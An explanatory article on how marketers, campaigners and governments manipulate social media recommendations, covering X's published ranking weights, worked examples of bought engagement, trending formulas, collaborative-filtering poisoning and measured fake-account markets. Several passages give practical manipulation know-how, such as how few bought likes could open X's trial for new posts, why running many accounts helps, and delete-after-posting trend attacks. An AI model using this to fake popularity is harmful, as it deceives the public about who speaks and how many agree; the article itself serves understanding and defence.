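# How campaigners and advertisers exploit social media recommendations to promote products and ideas

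## What are social recommendations, and who tries to exploit them?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) hold far more posts than anyone could look at, so they select a few for each user. Much of this selection depends on what other people have done. A video that many viewers finish appears in more feeds, a phrase that many accounts repeat climbs a trending list, and an advert may carry the name of a friend who follows the brand. Any feature that shows people content because of what others did with it is a social recommendation mechanism. The actions that platforms record, such as viewing, liking, commenting, sharing and following, are called engagement.

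Recommendation systems respond to what users do, so people can influence recommendations by arranging that behaviour. Record companies pay people to use a song in their videos, shops buy likes, and governments run hundreds of accounts under invented names. Some of this is ordinary marketing, some is fraud, and a fair amount falls between the two.

### Signals that people see and signals that only the platform sees

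Like counts, follower numbers, trending lists and a friend's name beside an advert are visible to users and influence them directly. People tend to take others' visible approval as evidence that something is good or true, which psychologists call social proof. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar face creams, one with 40 likes and one with 40,000, has some reason to prefer the popular one, since 40,000 people may know something about it. This reasoning fails if the 40,000 likes all came from a single supplier.

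Visible numbers also shape what people think others believe. *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), the German Weizenbaum Institute's account of its research, calls these impressions "second-order beliefs" and notes that manipulation campaigns often target them. A voter may keep her own opinion but come to believe that most of her neighbours hold the opposite one.

The visible numbers are only a small share of the signals that the ranking system receives. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, van Eeden and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Dutch parliament, separates the signals that users give consciously, such as pressing "like", from those they give without noticing, such as lingering on a photo. In one of its examples, Instagram predicts whether a user will abandon a Reel (a short video) within three seconds, based partly on how often people skipped it within two seconds of opening it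 and how often they watched with the sound on. TikTok measures watch time to the millisecond, according to the Mozilla Foundation, while viewers have little idea how long they spend on the videos they like. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong sign of interest, and living in the same country as the video's maker as an example of a weak one.

Many actions, such as likes, both add to the count shown under a post and feed into the platform's prediction of who else might enjoy it, so a buyer can affect both with one purchase. Skips are a problem for the buyer because, at least in principle, real viewers who abandon a video after two seconds contradict the thousand likes purchased for it.

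### From followed accounts to ranked feeds

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes three successive designs for deciding which posts users see. In the earliest, the subscription model, users saw only posts from accounts they followed. Neither Facebook nor Twitter had a button for resharing posts in the 2000s. Resharing produced the network model, in which a post could spread well beyond its author's followers as long as people kept passing it on. Twitter used this model almost exclusively until 2016. In the algorithmic model, the platform predicts which posts from any account a user is most likely to engage with, and shows those first. TikTok's "For You" feed is the best-known example.

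Engagement-based ranking orders posts by predicted engagement. Platforms mix it with the older designs. According to Ex and colleagues, Twitter's rule in 2023 was that half of each personalised timeline should come from accounts the user did not follow, however many accounts they followed.

The motive was largely commercial, since longer visits leave room for more adverts. According to Ex and colleagues, many big platforms switched to engagement-ranked feeds from 2016 onwards, reportedly because their own tests showed that people stayed longer and came back more. In a 2020 experiment, people with a roughly chronological Facebook feed spent 20% less time there than people with the engagement-ranked feed; on Instagram the gap was 10%. Twitter users with a chronological timeline viewed 38% less content a day. More recently, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, credited ranking improvements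 in the last quarter of 2025 with a 7% rise in views of non-advertising feed and video posts on Facebook (*2026: AI Drives Performance*, 2026).

Platforms also had a practical reason to use engagement. A platform can't measure how showing someone one post will affect their loyalty a year later, but it learns within seconds whether they watched or liked it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes engagement as a proxy for what the company actually cares about.

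People disagree about whether users wanted the change. In November 2025 a US federal judge, James Boasberg, rejected the government's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025), he reasoned that Meta's emphasis on videos from strangers met consumer preferences and did not make the product worse. He found it "impossible to believe" that consumers would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of a decade earlier (Lima-Strong, *Key Excerpts*, 2025). But Ex and colleagues cite the behavioural economists Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who argue that impulsive behaviour is a poor guide to what people want in the long run. The time-on-platform experiments can't settle the dispute because they measure only use, and the two sides disagree about whether use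 shows preference.

Friends' posts now make up a smaller share of what people see on Facebook. Stepanov (2021), in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report*, put the share of posts that users saw from family and friends at 57%. By the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts made up 20.2% of views in the main US feed, and posts from sources the viewer had no connection with made up 36.6%, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). The comparison is rough because a post can fit several categories (a friend may post in a group, for instance), and the report's companion guide explains that Meta counts each view once, under the first category that applies, starting with recommended posts. The figures also leave out adverts and everything outside the main feed. But the court in the monopoly case also found that friends' content had a small share, taking up only 17% of Americans'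 time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram, as SpaceDaily reported.

In a feed of followed accounts, a newcomer with something to promote had to build a following, persuade people with followings to pass the message on, or buy adverts. A ranked feed can show an unknown account's post to many strangers if the first people who see it respond well. TikTok says that neither follower count nor an account's earlier successes are direct factors in its recommendations, though it also says that accounts with many followers tend to get more views. The Knight essay cites research in which a TikTok account's most-viewed video drew, on average, 64 times as many views as its median one. This gives promoters a reason to make many posts and put little into each.

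Amplification is the extra reach a post gets under one ranking method compared with a stated alternative, with user behaviour held constant. Ex and colleagues take this definition from the researchers Luke Thorburn, Jonathan Stray and Priyanjana Bengani. People often use the word more loosely, for any post that a lot of people saw. If 10,000 people see a post in an engagement-ranked feed and 4,000 would have seen it in a chronological one, the ranking amplified it two and a half times relative to the chronological feed. The choice of alternative matters because no feed is neutral. A chronological feed, for example, favours whoever posts most often. Buying likes interferes in a different way, by falsifying the behaviour that the ranking method takes as input while leaving the method itself unchanged.

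### Three routes to reach

A bakery that wants more customers can buy an advert on Instagram, which then shows people nearby a picture of its croissants with a "sponsored" label. *Defining Online Paid Content*, by Nichols and Spencer, describes a less obvious kind of paid promotion, the boosted post, which is an ordinary post that its owner pays the platform to show more widely. Boosted posts look much like adverts in the feed, but some platforms keep public archives of their adverts, and these often leave boosted posts out. In both cases the platform receives the money, so it knows that somebody paid.

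The bakery can also earn attention. For example, it films a wedding cake collapsing, viewers watch to the end and send the clip to friends, and the platform shows it to more people. The bakery pays no fee for this, but nobody can guarantee that it will happen. Asking viewers to "like and subscribe" also counts as earning attention, because the bakery is openly asking for signals.

The bakery can also fake the signals or secretly pay for them. It might buy 5,000 likes from an engagement seller, a business that supplies fake engagement, meaning likes, views, comments, shares or follows from automated accounts or from people paid to act interested. Or it might give a local food enthusiast with a popular account €200 to rave about the croissants without mentioning the money. That person is a paid creator, meaning anyone who accepts payment to post on social media for a company, campaign or cause,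 however small their following. Nichols and Spencer count gifts, access and opportunities as payment, as well as cash.

Bought likes and secret fees mislead people in different ways. The enthusiast's followers may be real and their likes sincere; they are wrong only about why she is praising the croissants. If she added a notice that the bakery had paid her, which the trade calls disclosure, the post would become something close to an advert. A notice couldn't make the 5,000 likes honest, because they never represented real approval.

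### Who uses these methods, and whom they hire

Brands want sales, and a product that already looks popular is easier to sell. Music labels want a song in as many videos as possible, partly because TikTok uses the sound attached to a video to help decide who sees it. Candidates want votes, donations and the appearance of momentum. Advocacy groups and industry lobbies want public opinion to look settled so that legislators feel safe following it.

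Governments use the same methods to strengthen support at home and to sway or divide the public in other countries. The Weizenbaum Institute describes accounts linked to the Chinese embassy in London that posed as British users to promote the ambassador. Suspicions of similar activity contributed to the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Scammers generally have simpler aims, such as getting a deposit or raising the price of a cryptocurrency they are about to sell.

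Foreign governments get most of the press coverage, but they may not be typical. Most of the coordinated networks examined in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) belonged to media groups, activists, and advertisers of gambling and scams. The Weizenbaum researchers mention a campaign for a coal mine that had both commercial and political aims. They also warn that most studies that identify campaigns rely on data Twitter chose to release, and that undetected campaigns never enter the literature. Any ranking of the worst offenders therefore has the same gaps.

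Few of these actors do the work themselves. Marketing agencies recruit creators and tell them what to post. Other firms employ people to argue online under false names, or sell access to networks of fake accounts. The trade is open enough that Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, could use bought engagement in a 2025 experiment to test how well platforms catch it. Outsourcing protects the client, because investigators who identify the accounts often cannot find out who commissioned them.

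It also creates a conflict between the client, who wants a convincing show of public feeling, and the hired workers, who want to earn their fee with as little effort as possible. In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) expect such workers to copy the same text across many accounts instead of inventing believable people.

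### Who is speaking, and how many agree

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Genuine grassroots movements coordinate too. But according to Schoch and colleagues, their members take cues from one another and take part because they want to, whereas astroturfers follow central instructions for some reward and hide the arrangement. Astroturfing doesn't require false posts or automated accounts.

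Platforms use a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term for "adversarial threat actors" who use false identities in sophisticated ways, whatever the accounts post. Rogers and Righetti observe that Meta has narrowed its definition over time, so some activity it once covered can now stay on the platform. If a campaign falls outside the definition, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is honest. For example, creators who post under their own names but conceal that they were paid seem to fall outside it, even when the campaign that hired them is plainly astroturf.

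The practices under all these labels can mislead viewers about who is speaking or how many people agree. The advertising version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* rule covers both deceptions by forbidding advertisers to use inauthentic accounts to deceive people about their identity or the "origin, popularity, or purpose" of their content. The two can occur separately. A secretly paid creator misleads followers about whose message they are hearing, while a company that buys likes for its own clearly named page misleads people only about its popularity.

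Campaigns with fake accounts usually do both at once. Around the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, journalists at RTL Nieuws investigated more than 550 accounts on X that posed as Dutch users, some under the names of well-known Dutch people. Operators in West Africa ran most of them, including at least 225 from Nigeria. As Ex and colleagues recount, the accounts sent over 23,000 posts. Most were reposts of outspoken Dutch citizens, which made those citizens' views look more popular than they were. Two experts told RTL that they suspected Russian involvement. Only X knows how many people saw the posts.

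## How does engagement turn into reach?

X is the only big social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, so the inner workings of its "For You" feed are the easiest to study. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' complaints that the January 2026 release didn't help them understand how the platform works. X published a much fuller release on 13 August. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like") (2026) reports that it included the weights the live system gives to different kinds of engagement.

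### Gathering the posts

When someone opens the feed, the system first collects a pool of candidate posts. According to the notes to X's code (X, 2026), these come from two main sources. One is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a search of the whole platform for posts that might suit the user, which is how an unknown account reaches strangers.

To run this search, a model turns each user into a list of numbers, based partly on what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It turns each post into a list of the same length. The system then multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results (a dot product). Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for cooking and one for football. A user with (0.9, 0.1) and a recipe with (0.8, 0.2) would give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The same user and a match report with (0.1, 0.9) would give 0.18, so the recipe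 would have the better chance of joining the pool. The real lists are far longer. Even X's miniature demonstration model uses 256 numbers, and none of them has a name like "cooking", because the model learns which patterns of behaviour matter without being given topics.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August code with the help of AI, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring, and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because a final round of checks for spam, violence and similar content removes some of the 50.

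### Predicting and adding up reactions

The ranking model doesn't produce a single estimate of how relevant a post is. It estimates how likely this particular user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, follow its author and so on, and also how likely they are to mute the author or report the post. The notes from May list 15 such predictions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about 60 in the August code. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

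Score = Σ (weight × probability of action)

In August the weight was 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. Take a user for whom the model predicts a 4% chance of a like, 0.4% of a reply, 0.1% of a copied link and 0.01% of a report (these probabilities are invented). The score is:

0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.004 + 20 × 0.001 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.0366

The like, the reply and the copied link each add 0.02 to the score, although their weights differ by a factor of up to 40. People copy links much less often than they press "like", and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites an explanation in the code that the weights partly make up for such differences. For a second user, with the same probabilities except a 0.03% chance of reporting the post, the score drops to −0.0102, so the system would rank the post below everything with a positive score.

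The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and the formula doesn't count the likes a post already has. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which spread when the weights came out, is therefore a misreading. Likewise, 5,000 bought likes don't add 2,500 points to a post. They can only help indirectly, by changing what the model predicts or by getting the post in front of more people.

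Other platforms seem to work in much the same way. Meta has said that Facebook's feed system gathers the available posts, looks at signals about them, makes predictions and gives each post a relevance score. An internal TikTok document that the *New York Times* described in 2021 contained a simplified formula like X's, which multiplied predicted likes, comments and viewing time by a value for each and added the results. But platforms differ in what counts most. TikTok treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest, whereas X's August code gave each second of expected viewing a weight of only 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like that was certain to happen.

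A feed can also correctly predict that someone will react to a post they won't be glad they saw. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest. A campaigner with an unpopular message may therefore reach quite a lot of people by provoking angry replies, as long as few people report the post or press "not interested".

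### Adjusting the order and testing new posts

After adding up a post's score, X's system adjusts it. In the August code, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also marks down repeat appearances by the same author. The first post keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, falling towards a floor of 25%. Ten equally good posts from one account would together keep about four posts' worth of score in a single user's pool, while ten posts from ten accounts would keep all ten. This is a reason to run many accounts instead of one busy one, although a further adjustment penalises posts that are too similar, so ten copies of the same advert would lose some of the advantage.

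X applies stricter checks on whether a post can be shown at all when the user doesn't follow its author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that don't apply when the user does. X tolerates more false alarms in a spam filter when a mistake only means that someone misses a post from an account they had never heard of. A network of new accounts with few real followers therefore mainly faces the stricter checks. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X has released a tool that shows account holders any labels limiting the reach of their account or posts.

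X also gives little-known accounts some help. A model that ranks posts by predicted engagement has little data on a new post by an unknown author, and X can't find out whether people like such posts without showing them. It therefore reserves a place in the feed to test them. In August, the system could move one post up to around position 15 or 16 if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it.

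The rules for this trial had changed by early December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a commentator who goes through each release with the AI model Claude. On his reading, authors with up to 50,000 followers now qualify, the trial covers a post's first two hours or first 200 views, and early likes decide which new post gets the place. He also reports that the first like and the 32nd like each open another route for strangers to find the post. A post that 4% of viewers like would get 8 likes in its first 200 views. If he has read the code correctly, buying only 24 more would open the second of these routes, assuming X didn't recognise them as fake.

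Anyone who builds a business on such details has to keep rereading the code, because the weights change. By Mick's account, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between, and X has begun labelling posts that beg for replies or shares. When Twitter first published its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms change these weights often and that publishing them might help people game the system. Both points still seem right. The frequent changes probably limit the value of any one trick, but a professional promoter can follow them more easily than an ordinary user.

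### Learning from the result

When a post appears on the screen, the platform records how the user reacts. The reaction is added to the user's history, which affects the next search for candidate posts, and engineers can also use the reaction as training data when they update the model. If the platform doesn't recognise a like as fake, the model learns from it in the same way as from a real one. For example, if a thousand fake accounts posing as cooking enthusiasts like a video about a frying pan, the model learns that cooking enthusiasts like that video.

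Nobody outside X can say how strong this effect is. X says it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant and leaves that to the model. Outsiders therefore learn less from reading the code than they once did. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, noted that earlier versions openly contained items about Elon Musk's posts and measurements of Republican and Democratic ones, while in the newer version a trained model controls the selection. Messing, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, had already called the 2023 release "highly redacted". The August 2026 weights improve on this, but they cover only the half of the formula that people set by hand, while the probabilities come from the model.

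### What a buyer gets: a worked example

A much simpler scoring rule makes it easier to see what bought engagement can and can't do. The following example is illustrative and no platform uses exactly this formula. Unlike X's, it works with counts of what viewers have already done:

Score = (likes + 10 × comments + 20 × shares) ÷ views

Suppose a post needs a score of 0.30 before the platform shows it more widely. A post has had 1,000 views, 40 likes, 4 comments and 2 shares, all from real users. Its owner then buys 100 accounts, all of which view and like the post. Twenty of them also comment and 10 share it. The platform shows the post to 10,000 more people, who react at the same rate as the first 1,000.

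| Stage | Views | Likes | Comments | Shares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest post | 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0.12 |
| After the purchase | 1,100 | 140 | 24 | 12 | 0.56 |
| After 10,000 more real views | 11,100 | 540 | 64 | 32 | 0.16 |

The purchase raises the post's score from well below the threshold to nearly twice the threshold. Only 39 accounts with the same mix of activity would have been enough. But real viewers dilute the effect, and after about 1,600 of them the score falls back below 0.30. If the platform checks the score continuously, the post's wider distribution ends at that point.

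To keep the run going, the buyer has to hold the score at 0.30. That takes roughly 380 more bought accounts for every 10,000 real views, so the total cost grows with the audience. A platform that counts only the latest 1,000 views would end the run sooner, because the bought reactions would drop out of the calculation.

The outcome is different for a post that people do like. Such a post might have a true score of 0.35 over a large audience but score only 0.12 at first, because the platform happened to show it to 1,000 people with little interest in it. The same 100 accounts get it shown to more people, after which it can stay above the threshold without further help. The buyer is therefore paying for a trial, which leads to lasting reach only if real people respond or the buyer keeps paying. This suggests that promoters with reasonably appealing material and no audience have more to gain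 than those whose material nobody wants. However, a short trial can be enough for some purposes, such as selling a cryptocurrency, where the seller may need only a few hundred buyers in one afternoon.

The example leaves out the possibility that real viewers are more likely to like a post that already has many likes. If they are, the honest rate isn't fixed at 0.12 and the decline will be slower. The example also leaves out the platform's efforts to find and discount fake accounts, which would make the decline faster.

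### Trending lists and sudden growth

Trending lists compare a topic's current volume with its usual volume. A list of the most-mentioned topics would hardly change from day to day, because people always post a lot about football, pop stars and the weather. When users accused Twitter in 2010 of keeping the hashtag #wikileaks off its list, the company replied that a very popular topic could fail to trend if conversation about it wasn't growing fast enough compared with an average day.

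Platforms don't publish their exact formulas, but a simple one has the right behaviour:

Surge = (posts this hour − usual posts per hour) ÷ √(usual posts per hour)

The surge is divided by the square root of the normal hourly count because counts fluctuate by chance, and large counts fluctuate more in absolute terms. Suppose a football club's hashtag normally gets 10,000 posts an hour and now gets 10,500. Its surge is 500 ÷ 100 = 5. A campaign slogan normally gets 25 posts an hour, until 200 hired accounts add 1,000 more by each posting it five times in one hour. Its surge is 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200, far higher than the hashtag's, with about a tenth as many posts.

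The size of a surge depends mostly on timing. If the same 1,000 posts came evenly over 30 days, they would add fewer than two an hour and the surge would be about 0.3, which nobody would notice. An organiser who can get 200 people to post at nine o'clock, or post from 200 phones, has a big advantage over a movement whose members post whenever they like. Ex and colleagues list coordinated posts and hashtags, along with hyperactive accounts, among the techniques that foreign governments use to exploit recommendation systems. Fan clubs and advocacy groups coordinate posts openly when they ask supporters to tweet at a set time.

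A new slogan also helps, since it has no history to exceed. The comparison with past activity also makes it hard to stay on the list. Once the system treats 1,025 posts an hour as normal, another surge of 200 takes more than 7,400 posts an hour. The organiser has to expand the campaign, switch to a new hashtag or hope that real users take over. Real users often at least look, because the list shows the phrase to people who would never have searched for it. Some of them will post about it, if only to ask why it is there, and so add to the activity the organiser paid for, as with the bought likes.

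### Misleading "people like you watched this"

Many recommendation systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of others with similar histories, without using any information about the content itself. If most people who watched one gardening video went on to watch another, the system suggests the second to anyone who has seen the first. X uses a much more complex version of the same idea to find candidate posts.

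The weakness is that some of the "people with similar histories" may be fake accounts. In another invented example, 200 people watched a popular running video. Of these, 30 also watched a video on stretching and 10 watched an advert for a protein powder. The system would recommend the stretching video, which 15% of them watched, ahead of the advert, which 5% watched. The powder company then sets up 60 fake accounts that watch both the running video and the advert. Now 70 of the running video's 260 viewers, or 27%, have watched the advert, while the stretching video's share has fallen to under 12%. The system begins to recommend the advert to real runners as something that people like them enjoy.

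The fake accounts succeeded by copying the habits of runners, the intended audience. Sixty accounts that watched only the advert would have raised its view count without connecting it to runners. Operators therefore have a reason to let their accounts behave like ordinary users, following popular accounts and sharing popular posts, well before they have anything to sell.

The security company F-Secure ran a similar experiment on Twitter data, described in *New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated*. Its researchers built simple recommendation models that measured people's tastes by whom they retweeted. They then added fake retweets to the data, retrained the models, and checked whether a chosen account was now recommended to a small group of users. It was, even with very few added retweets, provided the researchers chose the right accounts to do the retweeting.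 Many accounts in the data, including some the experiments focused on, are no longer on Twitter, so Twitter may have noticed similar behaviour itself.

But F-Secure's models were deliberately basic, and the researchers couldn't tell how closely they resembled the ones platforms use. A production system has far more data, so a handful of retweets should normally count for less, and the platform can ignore suspicious accounts. The experiment is good evidence that the method has this weakness, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to exploit on a real platform.

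Bots can also affect people who never come across them. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (2022), Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian simulated a population whose members changed their opinions in response to what a recommender showed them. They ran the simulation with and without a single bot, which made up 1% of the population, and kept everything else identical, including the random numbers. The bot had only limited direct contact with other users, but the average opinion shifted and almost every member ended up with a somewhat different view, including those who never interacted with it. The recommender had learned from the bot's behaviour and so changed what it recommended to everyone else.

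If real platforms behave at all like the simulation, counting how many humans replied to or shared a bot's posts will miss part of its influence. The size of that part is unknown, because the simulated users were simple mathematical agents without the habits and loyalties that make real people hard to persuade.

### When users coordinate openly

Ordinary users manipulate recommendations too, and some regard it as a form of protest. People who believe that a platform suppresses posts by marginalised creators sometimes organise to like and comment on them. On TikTok, for instance, readers have agreed to engage more with books by marginalised authors. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had engaged with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw.

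Their paper examines whether this can work in theory. In their model, the platform fills a table with ratings, which stand for any kind of engagement. Each user has a row and each item has a column. The table is too large for the platform to learn every detail, so it keeps only the strongest patterns and treats the rest as noise. When a majority of users like popular items and a minority like niche ones, the minority's tastes may be among the details it discards, in which case it recommends popular items to everyone.

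An example with invented numbers shows how a campaign can change what a platform recommends. One hundred readers rate a bestseller 1, and nine other readers rate a niche novel 1. The strength of each pattern, formally its singular value, is here the square root of the number of readers, so 10 for the bestseller and 3 for the novel. If the platform ignores patterns weaker than 4, it recommends the bestseller to the nine readers. The campaign then gets 20 of the bestseller's fans to rate the novel 0.8 as well. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to about 4.3, so the platform uses it and recommends the novel to the nine readers. The 20 helpers still get the bestseller because they rated it higher.

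If the helpers gave the novel more than 1, the platform would treat it as their preference and recommend it to them as well, so 1 is the upper limit. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a boost between these two limits improves recommendations for some users and makes them worse for nobody. They also give a procedure for choosing the size of the boost, but it requires the participants to share information with one another.

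To test the idea on more realistic data, the researchers trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, using records from the book-review site Goodreads. They then altered the records as if 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had each added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older books by some of the niche authors. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, while the model's overall accuracy barely changed. However, a real campaign on TikTok would be unlikely to reach even a small fraction of that 80% participation.

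In the model, a platform that tries to maximize engagement does better when the protesters' campaign succeeds, because participants engage more than they otherwise would. So a platform that earns money from engagement has little financial reason to stop the campaign.

The mathematical result holds even if the helpers are insincere or aren't human. Twenty bought accounts would have the same effect as the 20 fans if they rated both books in the same way. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help to study bots and organised negative reviewing. The good outcome in the example depends on the nine readers who already wanted the novel. If a company uses the same technique to promote a product that nobody would otherwise have wanted, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone's recommendations will get better.

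## How are fake accounts and bought engagement used?

A shop that wants 5,000 likes can pay an engagement seller for them instead of creating 5,000 accounts itself. It specifies the post, and the count usually rises within a day or two. The seller depends on other businesses for phone numbers, ready-made accounts and ways of taking payment.

### From phone number to delivered like

Platforms try to stop fake accounts by asking new users to enter a code from a text message or solve a puzzle that is hard for software. Some businesses sell ways around both checks, so the checks mostly raise the price of a fake account. Some operators run their accounts on phone farms, which are racks of real smartphones that make one operator look like many users. Others take over real people's accounts, for example by offering free followers to anyone who hands over a password.

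Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who study this market for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compared wholesale prices of fake accounts in 2025. An Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents and one on X 1.3 cents. Accounts on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook cost between 6.7 and 8.6 cents, Bluesky accounts 11.6 cents, and accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, 71.5 cents. The researchers treat a high price as a sign of good defences, since sellers charge more for accounts that are hard to make. But buyers will also pay less for an account that probably won't last a month. That might explain why accounts on X were so cheap even though X deleted most of the fake accounts in the researchers' own experiment.

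Sellers offer fixed packages, such as 100 comments or 1,000 views. In 2025, €10 could buy 156,000 views on X. Comments take more work, and in 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that comments cost several times as much as likes or views. The most expensive of the six sellers they used that year was Russian, and those in the US and UK were among the cheapest. The researchers had expected Russian sellers to be the cheapest.

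Most sellers take cryptocurrency. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten payments from the 2025 experiment and could trace only four to a seller. The other six went through payment companies that pool many customers' money. One address, which probably belongs to a seller in Russia, had received $265,261 in 681 payments since September 2023, or about $390 each. At the prices in the experiment, that would pay for tens of millions of likes and views. A seller labelled as British had received $123,714 in 1,307 payments. Both sellers may have other addresses, so their real income could be much higher.

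### The 2025 test purchases

Between September and November 2025, the NATO centre's researchers set up 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts, some of them AI-generated. They bought engagement for these posts from ten sellers and received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, which they traced to 30,011 accounts. Each account averaged roughly three actions, so few would have looked busy. The four totals add up to 99,045, slightly below the "over 100,000" in the published summary. The researchers also bought followers, which may account for the difference.

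The cost is less certain. The main text gives €252 for these purchases, but the summary gives the same sum for a separate test with adverts, whose two parts (€130 and €121) add up to almost exactly that. The ten cryptocurrency payments came to about $230, which does not match €252. If €252 is right for the ordinary posts, each like, view, comment or share cost about a quarter of a cent. Even twice €252 would be a very small sum for a business.

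The researchers checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement still online, 2024 | Fake engagement still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 99% | 84% |
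| TikTok | 4% | nearly 100% | 68% or 83% |

The published report gives TikTok's 2025 figure as 68.13% in the table and 83.13% in the text. The text describes TikTok's result as weak, like Instagram's, which fits the higher figure better. Either figure is an improvement on 2024, but the lower one would rank TikTok ahead of Facebook and VKontakte.

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, the highest share since the experiments began in 2019. Without VKontakte, the average is about 43%. VKontakte had removed only 2% a year earlier, and the researchers suggest that the increase in its removals may reflect wider efforts to tighten control online, though they can't establish the cause.

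The five other platforms that appear in both rounds still improved, from an average of about 18% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 round involved only 44 posts and €58, and platforms had four weeks to remove accounts instead of five. The earlier averages are also uncertain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues originally put them at 25% for 2021, 16% for 2022 and 15% for 2024, but the latest report gives 20%, 14% and 13%. The 2025 average is far higher than any of these figures.

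Removing a fake account doesn't necessarily remove its likes. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of the bought engagement in place. TikTok removed at least 17% of the bought engagement but only 4% of the accounts, so the rest could be used for other customers.

X's trial for new posts may last only two hours, so likes that disappear in the third week will already have had any effect on ranking. Delivery speed is therefore probably a better guide to how well a platform resists fake engagement than how much of it remains after four weeks. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of orders within 72 hours in 2025, down from 96% in 2024. The experiment shows that fake engagement is cheap and often survives, but it didn't measure how many real people saw the posts because of the purchases.

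Reporting the accounts helped only a little. Five days after the researchers reported a sample, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter, X 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts they showed it but left it on the rest, so it could evidently recognise the engagement once someone pointed it out. After the 2024 round, the researchers suspected that most platforms had missed their purchases because the orders were so small. If so, a large campaign might be easier to catch, unless its organiser split it into small orders from several sellers.

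### Adverts from bought accounts

The researchers also tested adverts on five platforms. They bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and set up an ordinary bought account to advertise on X. For €130 they got 206,234 views and 200 likes. The platforms' own advertising systems supplied these views, so most of the viewers were presumably real. The views cost about 63 cents per 1,000, ten times as much as fake views on X, but fake views don't put the post in front of anybody.

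They then spent €121 on fake comments for the adverts. After three days, Instagram showed 340% of the number they had ordered, X about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. Sellers may deliver extra to make up for the comments they expect to lose. TikTok and Facebook seem to guard adverts much more closely than ordinary posts, perhaps because advertisers are their paying customers.

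The main lesson of the advert test is that a buyer can combine real reach with fake approval. Someone who sees an advert for an unfamiliar face cream may discount the advert but believe the apparently delighted customers commenting underneath it. The reported total of 17,442 comments on adverts is so close to the 17,553 for ordinary posts that one may include the other. If so, the ordinary posts received hardly any comments, but this wouldn't affect the main lesson.

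### Fake trends in Turkey

In Turkey, sellers found a way to get phrases onto Twitter's trending list while leaving almost no trace. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how hundreds of accounts posted a phrase within a few minutes and then deleted their posts. Each post also contained a few random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which probably helped it get past the spam filters. Twitter's system still counted the deleted posts. In 71% of the cases where the researchers could establish the timing, the accounts had deleted every post before the phrase reached the list.

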